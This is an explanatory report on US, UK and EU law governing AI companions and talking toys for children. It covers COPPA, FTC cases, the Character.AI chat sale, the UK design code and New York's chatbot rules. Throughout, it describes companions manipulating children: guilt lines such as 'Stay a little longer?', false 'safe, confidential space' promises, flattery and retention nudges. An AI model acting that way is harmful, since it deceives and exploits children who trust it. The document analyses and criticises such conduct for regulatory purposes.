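COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998, is the main US law on what a company may do with a young child's confidences. The FTC enforces it through a detailed rule, and state attorneys general can also enforce it.

The rule covers the company if its online service is directed to children under 13, or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child that young. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, characters, music, language and advertising, along with evidence about who uses it. A plush dragon that tells bedtime stories is clearly directed to children, and printing "13+" on the box wouldn't change that if the advertisements show five-year-olds.

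COPPA is harder to apply to general chatbots. A company whose terms require users to be at least 13, and whose product isn't aimed at younger children, generally has no COPPA duties until it learns that a particular user is under 13. A nine-year-old might mention being in fourth grade, but it is unclear whether the company has actual knowledge of the child's age if only software has processed the remark. The company also has some incentive not to find out.

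**Personal information** includes a full name, an address, a photograph, a recording of the child's voice and an identifier that can be used to recognize a device over time. The most important category for companions is anything the company learns from the child about the child or the parents and combines with one of those items. For example, "scared of the dark" becomes personal information when the company stores it under the child's account, though it isn't personal information by itself.

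The rule defines collecting to include prompting or encouraging a child to submit personal information, so the dragon's question about school is already part of the regulated conduct.

Before the first question, the company must give the parent a direct notice of what information it will collect, how it will use it and who will receive it. It must also post a privacy policy. Then it must get verifiable parental consent, using a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. A parent can sign a form, call trained staff, show identification or use a credit card in a transaction that triggers a notice to the cardholder. If the company will use the information only internally, an email followed by a confirming step is enough.

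Voice recordings get special treatment because a toy without a keyboard needs them to take commands. In 2017 the FTC announced that it would not act against a company that recorded a child's voice without parental consent solely to replace typing, provided the company deleted the recording almost immediately. A child could then say "play the dinosaur song" without a parent's consent. The exception helps a simple voice remote much more than a companion, because a companion that asks for a name or saves a note about a child is collecting more than a command, and the company needs consent for that.

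After that, the parent may review what the company has collected from the child, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The company must secure the information and may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected.

If a companion tells an eight-year-old "I'll never tell anyone" and the company saves the conversation, the promise is false, because federal law lets the parent ask to review it. A companion for young children should never make that promise. It can say early on, and again when a child asks, that a grown-up may be able to see what they talk about. Some children may confide less as a result, including a few who fear the parent who holds the account, but those children have the most to lose from believing the promise.

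One part of the rule regulates persuasion directly. A company may not require a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game, prize offer or other activity. A companion that says "Tell me your biggest secret and my egg will hatch" would probably violate this requirement. It could probably still say "I told you my secret, so now you tell me yours," because the child can keep playing without answering, although many children would find this line harder to refuse.

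### The 2025 amendments

The FTC finished revising the rule in January 2025. The changes took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them.

Several changes to the rule matter for companions. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as a voiceprint that software can use to recognize a particular child. The rule now contains the exception for brief voice recordings, which was previously only a statement of enforcement policy. Companies must adopt a written retention policy that states why they keep children's information and when they will delete it, and they may not keep it indefinitely.

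A parent must also now consent separately before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A company that supplies a toy's language model is helping to run the service if it uses the child's words only to produce the toy's replies. If it also trains its own models on those words, the FTC, in its explanation of the amendments, treats that use as not integral, so the parent can refuse the training and still let the child have the toy.

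The retention rule limits persistent memory less than it appears to. A company that sells a toy "who remembers everything about you" can argue that the toy's purpose is to remember, so it needs the notes for as long as the child uses it. The company must still write down a deletion date or event, but if that event is "when the account closes," a remark the child made at four might still be available to the software when the child is eleven. The company could easily build in a shorter period for some information. For example, the toy could keep a name and a favorite story but delete worries after a few days, unless there is a safety reason to keep them.

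The COPPA rule lets companies collect some information without a parent's consent, such as a device identifier to keep the service working. In 2023 the FTC also proposed barring companies from using this information to send children push notifications that encouraged them to use the service more. The final amendments left this out, but the FTC said it remained concerned about techniques that prolong children's use and might pursue them under its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. COPPA therefore still has no specific ban on "I miss you" notifications. Even under the proposal, a company with the parent's consent could have kept sending them.

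### Three cases about devices in children's rooms

The Justice Department brought the three cases in this table on the FTC's behalf, and each ended in a settlement.

| Company and year | Allegations | Civil penalty | Main terms of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTech, 2018 | Its Kid Connect app, used with its electronic toys, collected children's information without proper notice or consent; the company failed to secure it and falsely claimed to encrypt it | $650,000 | Obey COPPA, stop misrepresenting security, run a security program with outside audits for 20 years |
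| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and did not fully honor parents' deletion requests | $25 million | Delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and stop using data that parents had asked it to delete to improve products |
| Apitor, 2025 | The app for its programmable robots contained another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without parents' knowledge or consent | $500,000, suspended because Apitor could not pay | Obtain consent, make sure outside software complies, delete the data |

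The VTech case, which followed a 2015 hack, was the FTC's first children's privacy case about internet-connected toys. The penalty was roughly a dollar for each of the about 638,000 children with Kid Connect accounts. Amazon's was about $31 for each of the more than 800,000 children with their own Alexa profiles. Both penalties would be small for a large company, and the deletion terms may have mattered more.

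Amazon's case involves the product most like a companion. According to the complaint, the company told parents they could delete recordings but kept written transcripts of some of what their children had said. Amazon defended long retention partly as a way to improve speech recognition. The recordings were valuable for training because children's speech differs from adults'. The FTC essentially replied that the data's usefulness did not excuse ignoring a retention limit. A toy maker that wants to use children's conversations to improve its next toy has the same incentive to keep them.

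In Apitor's case, the software that collected the locations came from a supplier in China, and Apitor's Android app required users to turn on location sharing. The robots were building kits for children aged 6 to 14 and did not converse as a companion does. The case matters to companion makers because small toy companies assemble their products from other companies' parts and remain responsible for what those parts collect.

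Orders can also cover what a company has built with the data. Jones describes the 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to destroy specified children's data and any models or algorithms developed with information collected from under-13s through the program. Having to destroy a model is a much stronger deterrent than a dollar per child, at least for a company whose main asset is a model.

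Newer toys can also expose children's conversations. In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could open the web console for the talking toy Bondu and read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly, but the chats could be exposed only because Bondu had saved them.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker and founders on January 8, 2026. According to Jones, the suit alleged that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. These remain allegations, and the company has since entered bankruptcy.

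### The FTC's questions to seven companies

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners voted to issue the orders under the FTC's power to conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

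The orders cover much more than consent forms. They include questions about how the companies make money from user engagement, turn what users type into replies, and develop and approve characters. Other questions cover how the companies test for harm before and after release, reduce it, inform users and parents, enforce age limits, and use or share what people reveal in conversation. Honest answers about engagement could show why some companions discourage users from saying goodbye, a reason outside researchers can't see.

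None of the seven is a toy company, so the study may reveal much about teenagers who use chat services but very little about young children who play with AI toys.

In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC for a briefing on the inquiry and urged it to include older adults. Their letter mentions no findings and implies that the FTC was still collecting data. Such studies are usually slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, a report on companions would appear around the middle of 2029.

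### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Creditors wanted the company to sell its assets, which included years of private conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes chats about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some with characters that presented themselves as therapists or doctors.

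The proposed sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that it also included IP addresses, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The buyer might therefore receive both a teenager's chats about self-harm and the risk score the company assigned to that teenager.

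Character.AI users had reason to expect their chats to stay private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing in which the chatbot, asked whether conversations were private, called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. But the privacy policy allowed personal information to be transferred if the company was sold. The company had updated that policy on July 1, while it was already looking for a buyer.

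This conflict between the character's promise and the company's policy matters legally. In 2000 a bankrupt online toy store, Toysmart, tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC sued and also accused the store of collecting children's details through a dinosaur trivia contest without parental consent. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress responded in 2005 by restricting the sale of personal information when a bankrupt company's disclosed policy forbids the transfer, and by letting the court appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it. Character.AI's written policy did not forbid the transfer. It is unclear whether a promise that a chatbot made up in conversation could count as the company's policy, but a 13-year-old who read the chatbot's answer would almost certainly not have read the written policy.

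Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they expected of any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on using chats to train models in ways users had not consented to. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a post about the states' filing on the blog Bot Mutiny, adds that they wanted every user to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. Character.AI had removed open-ended chats for minors in 2025, but a new owner could bring them back, so the states also wanted limits on such chats.

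Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the app's first proposed buyer, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its $10 million opening bid on November 14. Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that, under the terms of the bid, the new owner would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data. A privacy ombudsman joined the case on November 18. On November 20, a coalition that had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

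The states appear to have won part of what they asked for. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the technology, but not to users' chat histories. Adults' conversations would move with the app so that those users could keep talking to their characters. The judge must approve both deals, and the company expected a hearing on December 7 and 8.

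Excluding minors' accounts protects only those the company knows are minors. The states argue that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so it probably classified many young users' conversations as adult data. A 12-year-old who entered a false birth year in 2023 could still have every chat transferred. A cautious buyer could ask the company to screen accounts before the transfer for signs that the user is a child. Screening would require more analysis of private chats, but without it the company would transfer them unexamined.

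Jones argues that deleting conversations doesn't remove what a model learned from them, and that models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, and points to the Kurbo order as a possible remedy. Creditors would bear the cost, because destroying the models would take away much of what the buyer is paying for, and a delay is expensive for a company losing millions a month. But according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. A court-appointed expert could start by reviewing those records, which wouldn't require destroying anything.

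### What a parent's consent doesn't cover

Suppose the maker of an AI dragon companion complies fully with COPPA. The parent reads a clear notice and agrees. The company encrypts the child's conversations, shares them with nobody and deletes them on schedule. One evening the child tells the dragon they are afraid that Maya and Leo don't like them. A week later, when the child wants to stop playing, the dragon says, "I'd never leave you out like Maya did. Stay a little longer?"

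If the notice said that the company would use conversations to personalize the dragon's replies, COPPA probably offers no further protection. The FTC might still use its general powers to challenge the line as unfair or deceptive, but it would have to prove that separately, and the parent's consent to the data collection wouldn't settle the question.

Part of the difficulty is that parents consent before the first conversation, perhaps with the toy already unwrapped, when nobody knows what the child will confide or how the software will use it. Better notices would help a little. A parent could understand "the toy remembers what upsets your child and may mention it to encourage more play," and many would refuse. But even a parent who accepted those terms would only be permitting the company to keep and use that information, and the child would still be under pressure.

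Data rules indirectly limit manipulation. A company that deletes its records of a child's worries each night can't build a sales pitch on them a month later, and one that never asks about friendships won't have a friend's name to use. This is a good reason to collect less data, even from families who would consent to more. Data rules don't prevent tactics that need no memory, such as promising a child one more secret at bedtime.

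COPPA also covers only children under 13. Once a child turns 13, the company no longer needs a parent's consent under the federal rule to ask the same questions, and the answers at that age are likely to include first crushes, family fights and, for some, thoughts of self-harm.

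## How the UK Age Appropriate Design Code limits persuasion

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code protects all minors, including those 13 and older. It limits what data companies collect and some of the ways they use it to influence people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code and enforces the law behind it.

### Legal force and reach

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to write the code, which took effect on September 2, 2020. Companies had a year to adapt. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) explains that the code sets out how existing data protection law, mainly the UK GDPR, applies when minors use an online service, and isn't a new law.

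To fine a company, the ICO has to show that the company broke the underlying law, for example by using personal data unfairly. Departing from the code isn't enough on its own. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, so a company that ignored it will struggle to show that it treated minors fairly. Fines for serious breaches of the law can be up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

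Each of the code's 15 standards has a short headline followed by pages of explanation. The ICO judges companies against the headlines and describes the explanations as guidance that companies may follow in their own way. This weakens the code's limits on AI companions, because most of the specific advice about persuasion is in the explanations.

The code covers an online service if minors are more likely than not to use it, even if it isn't intended for them. It applies to connected toys, with or without a screen, and can apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK. A general chatbot can avoid COPPA until its maker learns that a user is under 13, but avoiding the UK code is much harder. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) makes it difficult for the maker of any popular chatbot to argue that minors probably don't use it.

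The code exempts online counseling and preventive services, such as health screening. General wellbeing apps don't qualify, but a company could try to use the exemption by marketing its companion as a counselor for lonely teenagers. The company would still have to obey the UK GDPR.

### How the standards limit what a companion does

A company must meet all the relevant standards. It must treat children's best interests as a primary consideration, consider their ages and assess the risks to them before launch. The standards on default settings, data minimization, data sharing and geolocation limit how much data the company collects and who receives it. The standards on detrimental use, profiling and nudge techniques limit what it does with the data. The rest cover clear explanations, parental controls, tools for exercising data rights, published policies and connected toys.

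The best interests standard lets a company make money from children, but the company must put the children's interests first if they conflict with its own. The standard alone probably wouldn't stop an AI companion in the form of a talking dragon from begging a child to stay, because the company could argue that companionship is good for a lonely child.

The standard on detrimental use is more helpful because it bars companies from using minors' data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, or in ways that go against industry codes, other regulations or government advice. Advertising and gaming already have rules against exploiting children's credulity and against urging them to buy something or to get their parents to buy it. If the dragon uses its record of a child's love of dinosaurs to say, "Ask your mom for the volcano game!", the company has used the child's data to break those rules.

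This standard also covers attempts to prolong use. The UK's Chief Medical Officers have advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features while research continues. Relying on that advice, the ICO says a feature probably breaks the law if it uses children's data to make stopping difficult. It tells companies to offer the choice to continue in neutral terms, without suggesting that a child who stops will lose out, and to let children take breaks without losing progress. A streak that resets after one missed day conflicts with this guidance, as does a virtual egg that hatches only if the child stays online tonight. Companies can't justify either feature on the grounds that harm is unproven.

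Default settings must give minors a high level of privacy unless the company has a compelling reason not to. Optional personalization has to stay off until the user turns it on. Defaults matter because people rarely change them. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an Ofcom experiment in which 95% of participants aged 13 and over still had the protective settings on at the end, though the social media platform was a mock one.

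A company doesn't have to offer a privacy setting for data that its core service needs. The maker of a toy sold on its memory could make the same argument here as under COPPA's retention rule, but the ICO warns that it will examine such claims very carefully. This one looks weak, since a toy dragon can tell a good story without knowing who left the child out at school. The safer reading is that long-term memory needs its own switch, set to off by default.

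Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person from their data. A companion does this when it infers from a week of bedtime chats that a child is anxious. The code requires profiling to be off by default, and a company may turn it on only with measures that protect the child from its harmful effects.

The headline of the code's nudge standard forbids only nudges that lead minors to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy protections. The ICO's 2019 consultation draft, *Age appropriate design*, would also have banned nudges to "extend their use", but the final headline omits this. A companion that says "Don't go, I'll be lonely" is asking for the child's time, so the ICO would have to challenge this mainly as a detrimental use of data.

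The nudge standard applies well when a child confides in a toy. The ICO's *Nudge techniques* tells companies not to exploit people's need for affirmation to get more data. A toy dragon that says "You're so brave for telling me! What else scares you?" rewards disclosure with praise. If the toy has no real need for the answer, the line probably breaks the standard.

The ICO's auditors use a separate guide, also called *Nudge techniques*, which goes further than the headline of the code's standard on nudging. It tells companies to avoid countdown offers that rush children into buying and purchases presented as one-time chances. It also suggests that they assess whether large numbers of notifications encourage excessive use. A company would be wise to follow the guide, but the courts, which must consider the code, have no duty to consider the guide.

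The code's standard for toys requires makers to build in effective tools for following the code. A plush dragon has no settings screen, so the tools might include a light that shows when it is recording and a physical switch that turns the microphone off. Under *Connected toys and devices*, another ICO audit guide, companies should make clear which business handles the data and what each is responsible for. This matters when one company makes the toy and another supplies the language model.

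### Five age bands

The ICO divides minors into five age bands and suggests how a company should treat each. This table gives its recommendations on nudging. Children in every band should start with high-privacy settings.

| Age | The code's description | If the user tries to weaken a privacy setting | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Pre-literate and early literacy | Nudge toward keeping it or involving an adult; present rules and avoid explanations | Nudge toward them |
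| 6 to 9 | Core primary school years | Nudge toward keeping it or involving an adult; explain simply, but still present rules | Nudge toward them |
| 10 to 12 | Transition years | Explain the risk, suggest involving an adult and encourage a conscious decision | Nudge toward them |
| 13 to 15 | Early teens | Explain the risk, encourage a conscious decision and mention sources of support, including parents | Suggest them |
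| 16 to 17 | Approaching adulthood | As for 13 to 15, with less emphasis on extra safeguards | Suggest them |

The code's 6-to-9 age band includes both children who don't yet recognize selling intent and many who do. The code starts relying on children's conscious decisions at age 10, when most still don't recognize persuasive intent.

The code's age bands allow a company to influence a young child for the child's own good. A dragon companion may encourage a 5-year-old to take a break without also presenting the benefits of continuing to play. With a 15-year-old, the companion should explain more and try less to influence what the teenager does.

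A company needs to know a user's approximate age to apply these recommendations. The ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code* notes that the standards on default settings and profiling only require a company to know whether the user is a minor, while the nudge standard recommends different designs for different ages. A general chatbot may have only a birth year that a 9-year-old made up. In that case, the company can apply the code's protections to everyone.

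### An impact assessment for a talking dragon

Before launching a service that minors are likely to use, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment describing what data it will use, the risks to users and how it will reduce them. The ICO worked with a toy manufacturer to publish an example for a connected toy, the *Sample Data protection impact assessment*. ForHumanity's *Sample Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2022), a one-page comment from an organization that develops audits for AI systems, highlights four areas in the ICO's sample, including data sharing that is on by default and data collection in private spaces without an adequate explanation of the safeguards.

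Suppose a company that makes a talking toy dragon for children aged 3 to 8 carries out an assessment. It first establishes that it needs one, which is easy because the toy is for children. It then describes the data and must record its commercial interests and any nudge techniques. If longer conversations lead more families to renew their subscriptions, it must record that too.

Next the company seeks the views of parents and children, or records why it hasn't. It also has to explain why it needs each kind of data. It then assesses risks. The ICO's list includes compulsive use, lost sleep, unfair commercial pressure, loss of autonomy and undermining parents' authority. Part of the dragon's assessment might look like this.

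| Data and where it goes | Persuasive feature it feeds | Risk to the child | Change of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's speech, sent to the model's supplier to produce replies | A new question whenever the child goes quiet or says good night | Lost sleep | End the chat after a goodbye, and ask at most once after a silence |
| Times and lengths of chats, kept on the maker's servers | "I miss you" messages sent when the child usually plays | Compulsive use | Send the child no notifications and stop keeping usage times for this purpose |
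| Notes on worries, stored in the child's profile | "I'd never leave you out like Maya did. Stay a little longer?" | Distress and loss of autonomy | Delete worries after a few days unless safety requires keeping them, and never use them to prolong a chat |
| Interests inferred from conversations, sent to the shop software | A recommendation for the volcano game | Unfair commercial pressure | Disconnect the profile from the shop and make any offer to the parent |

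The company has to judge how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Most children might ignore the remark about Maya, while a few might be upset for days, and an average across all children would hide this. The ICO advises companies to remember that some children are less resilient and to be cautious about severity, so the company should base its rating on the few who would be badly affected.

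If the planned changes would still leave a high risk, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead. Otherwise it signs off the assessment, makes the changes and repeats the assessment when it significantly changes how the toy uses data.

This assessment process can get a manipulative feature removed before any child uses it, which a lawsuit can't do. But the company assesses itself, so it could rate every risk as low. Parents would rarely find out, because the ICO recommends publishing assessments but doesn't require it.

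### The Snapchat My AI case

The ICO's best-known case about a chatbot and minors concerned Snap's impact assessment for My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Snap released My AI on its messaging app Snapchat, which accepts users from age 13. Paying UK subscribers got it in February 2023 and other UK users in April.

On October 6, 2023, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally found that Snap's assessment before launching My AI did not adequately consider the risks that the new technology posed to users' data, particularly the data of 13- to 17-year-olds. A final notice could have required Snap to stop processing data for My AI in the UK until it carried out an adequate assessment.

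The ICO never issued one. In May 2024 it closed the investigation without fining Snap, saying that the company had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had taken appropriate measures, and that its assessment now complied with the law.

The case established that a company can't add a chatbot to a service for teenagers and leave the risk assessment until later. It also showed that the process can be slow, since teenagers had been using My AI for about a year when the ICO closed the case. The ICO judged whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to people's data. It did not rule on whether My AI flattered teenagers, claimed to be their friend or discouraged them from leaving, so the case gives companion makers little guidance on what their products may say.

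### What companies changed and what the ICO has punished

Several large platforms changed features for minors shortly before the code's September 2021 deadline. TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m., and YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17. Both companies also faced pressure from US lawmakers, so the code was probably not the only cause. These changes affected how the services held users' attention, which suggests the code can influence more than privacy settings. SCL's *ICO to examine how mobile games protect children's online privacy* reports the regulator's own estimate that its later work with social media and video platforms improved privacy for up to 11.7 million young people.

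The fines have mostly been about age. In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, and then fined Reddit £14.47 million. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* cites the Reddit fine as evidence that the ICO can punish a service for failing to enforce its own minimum age. A company that doesn't know which users are minors can't protect them, so age checks are a sensible place to start. But neither case tested the nudge standard or involved a company selling AI companions.

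The ICO's recent work on AI has also focused on other matters. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. The changes include clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). A separate investigation of xAI's chatbot Grok was still open. Linkomies, in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, reports that the ICO also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which could give it a chance to address companions.

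The main development for toys came in June 2026, when the ICO published guidance on smart devices. Most makers will have to carry out an impact assessment, and the ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) says standards are even higher if children may use the product. Trethowans' *New guidance published by the ICO* (2026) lists toys among the products the guidance covers.

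The toys on sale suggest that guidance alone won't be enough. Mortimer (2026) reported in November, in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, that campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on the UK market with no evidence of safety testing. One was a plush bunny that gave sexualized answers to an adult tester who spoke as a young child. Its seller also offered voice cloning, so that the bunny could speak in a parent's voice. A child has good reason to obey a request in their mother's voice, so this feature alone warranted close attention in an impact assessment.

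On November 20, a group of 52 MPs and peers asked the government to take such toys off sale until their makers prove them safe. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reports that the request went to the Business Secretary, who already has powers to stop sales. Using those powers is a more promising way to deal with a dangerous toy from an obscure seller than a data protection case, which may take years and end in a fine that the ICO can't collect.

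### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put part of the code's approach directly into law. Companies designing online services that minors are likely to use must consider "children's higher protection matters." These include how best to protect and support minors, and the fact that their needs differ with age and development. According to the ICO, all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

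This strengthens the ICO's position against a company that gives a 4-year-old and a 16-year-old the same companion, because the ICO can rely on a duty in the Act as well as on the code's account of fairness. But the Act doesn't mention guilt, flattery or claims of friendship, so the ICO would still have to argue that a particular tactic fails to protect minors.

The Act also replaces the ICO with a new body, the Information Commission. The change comes at an awkward time. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* reports that the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 and that the government department responsible for the regulator was abolished soon afterward.

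### Manipulation without personal data

Data protection law applies only when someone processes personal data. It covers companions more readily than television commercials, because a companion has to process what a child says in order to answer. But some persuasion barely depends on the child's data. For example, a toy that promises every child one more secret at bedtime uses the child's words only to recognize a goodbye. The ICO could argue that this is still an unfair use of the child's speech, but the company could reply that the problem is the toy's script rather than its use of data.

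A toy that runs its language model entirely on an internal chip would be even harder to challenge under the code. If no data ever reaches the company, the company may not be processing any, and there may be no online service for the code to cover. Such a toy would be excellent for privacy, but it could still use persuasive tactics, such as crying at bedtime, as convincingly as a toy that used the internet.

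### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires the services it covers to protect everyone from illegal content and to protect minors from other harmful material, such as instructions for eating disorders. It applies to chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with each other, but not to standalone chatbots that only generate their own replies.

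Two similar products can therefore face different rules. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of sexualized images made with Grok. Ofcom could investigate the social network X over them, but it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. A talking dragon would probably fall outside the Act unless it looked up answers online. The government said in July 2026 that the Act already covered the majority of the chatbots minors use most, so the gap matters more for specialized companions and toys than for the most popular chatbots.

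The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close this gap. On December 8 the government opened a consultation on how to use that power. The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, the proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, and a dragon companion that makes a child feel guilty for going to bed isn't producing illegal content. Olunrewaju observes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that the UK's rules mostly regulate categories of content, and that a manipulative remark can consist of innocent words.

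The government's July plans come closer to regulating persuasion. They would keep under-18s off chatbot services that mainly offer sexualized content and stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. They would also require chatbots to give minors regular breaks, partly because of concern about emotional attachment. In the preceding consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 59% of 16- to 21-year-olds wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. These people chose to respond, so they may be more worried than the general public.

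The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had not decided how often the breaks should happen or how long they should last, and it left later regulations to define which chatbots are covered. It proposed no rule against a chatbot calling itself a friend or claiming to be lonely. Unless the regulations address what a chatbot says around a break, a companion could pause on schedule and tell a 10-year-old that it will be counting the minutes until they come back.

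## State and European laws on how companions may behave

Several recent laws regulate what a companion may say to a minor as well as what its maker does with data. Two deaths prompted much of this legislation. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over harm to minors, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. California named its new law after Raine, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a sponsor of New York's bill who cited his death. The laws that followed apply to talking toys for younger children as well as to the kind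 of chat services the two teenagers used.

| Law | What it restricts | Start date | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Twelve chatbot features for minors | January 1, 2027 | $25,000 per violation | State attorney general |
| New York chatbot toy ban | Making and selling the toys | February 22, 2027 | $15,000 per day for each violation | State attorney general |
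| California SB 1119 | Behavior, default settings and advertising | Mostly July 1, 2027 | Per affected minor, $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one | Public prosecutors, and some harmed minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |

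### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* confirms that Hochul signed the B version, published as New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). New York's legislature often amends a new law in its next session, so details could still change.

The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in text or sound, including ChatGPT as well as companions designed for children. It forbids companies from providing minors with twelve "unsafe" features. A system has one of these features if it produces the forbidden kind of output at any point in a conversation, so a company may be liable even if its companion usually behaves well.

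A companion may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to experience human emotions. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users cast them aside. But the provision also covers fictional characters, which may go too far. A toy that cries "My egg is cold!" as the dragon in a bedtime story is playing a living character. A court might decide that a clearly marked story suggests nothing about the toy itself, but a cautious company would still have the toy tell stories about a dragon rather than pretend to be one.

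Another provision forbids deceiving minors about the fact that the companion is a non-sentient machine. It covers output that could deceive even "credulous and unthinking" minors, so a company can't defend itself by arguing that most 7-year-olds would not have been fooled.

The law also forbids a companion from stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure. That rules out "I'm your friend" and probably "I'm your math teacher."

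A companion may not offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when a child asks for them. If a child asked the dragon about its favorite dinosaur, it would have to say something like "I'm a toy, so I don't have one. What's yours?" This rule goes well beyond the precaution supported by the Plymouth conformity experiment, that a companion ask for the child's view before giving its own.

New York bans flattery and sycophancy. The Stanford experiments on sycophantic advice give lawmakers good reason to worry about a companion that always takes the user's side. But the law defines neither term, so a company can't tell from it whether "Great job!" after a correct sum counts as flattery.

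The rule covers emotional questions that the user didn't prompt and that go beyond a direct response. The dragon may not open a conversation with "What was the worst part of school today?" If a child says "I'm scared to go home," asking what happened is surely a direct response. It is less clear what the dragon may ask a child who only says "I don't want to go to school."

Under the memory rule, a companion may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters if the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session. This is stricter than the twelve-hour limit usually described. If a child tells the dragon about Maya and Leo, switches it off and comes back after dinner, the dragon can't bring them up. The law restricts only the use of this information, although Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about minors' health.

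This limit would prevent a company from using a worry that a child shared in an earlier conversation to prolong the current one. It would also prevent a companion from using a peanut allergy that the child mentioned last week, because the rule has no safety exception. The rule covers only information acquired from the user, so a company could probably let a parent enter the allergy in an app.

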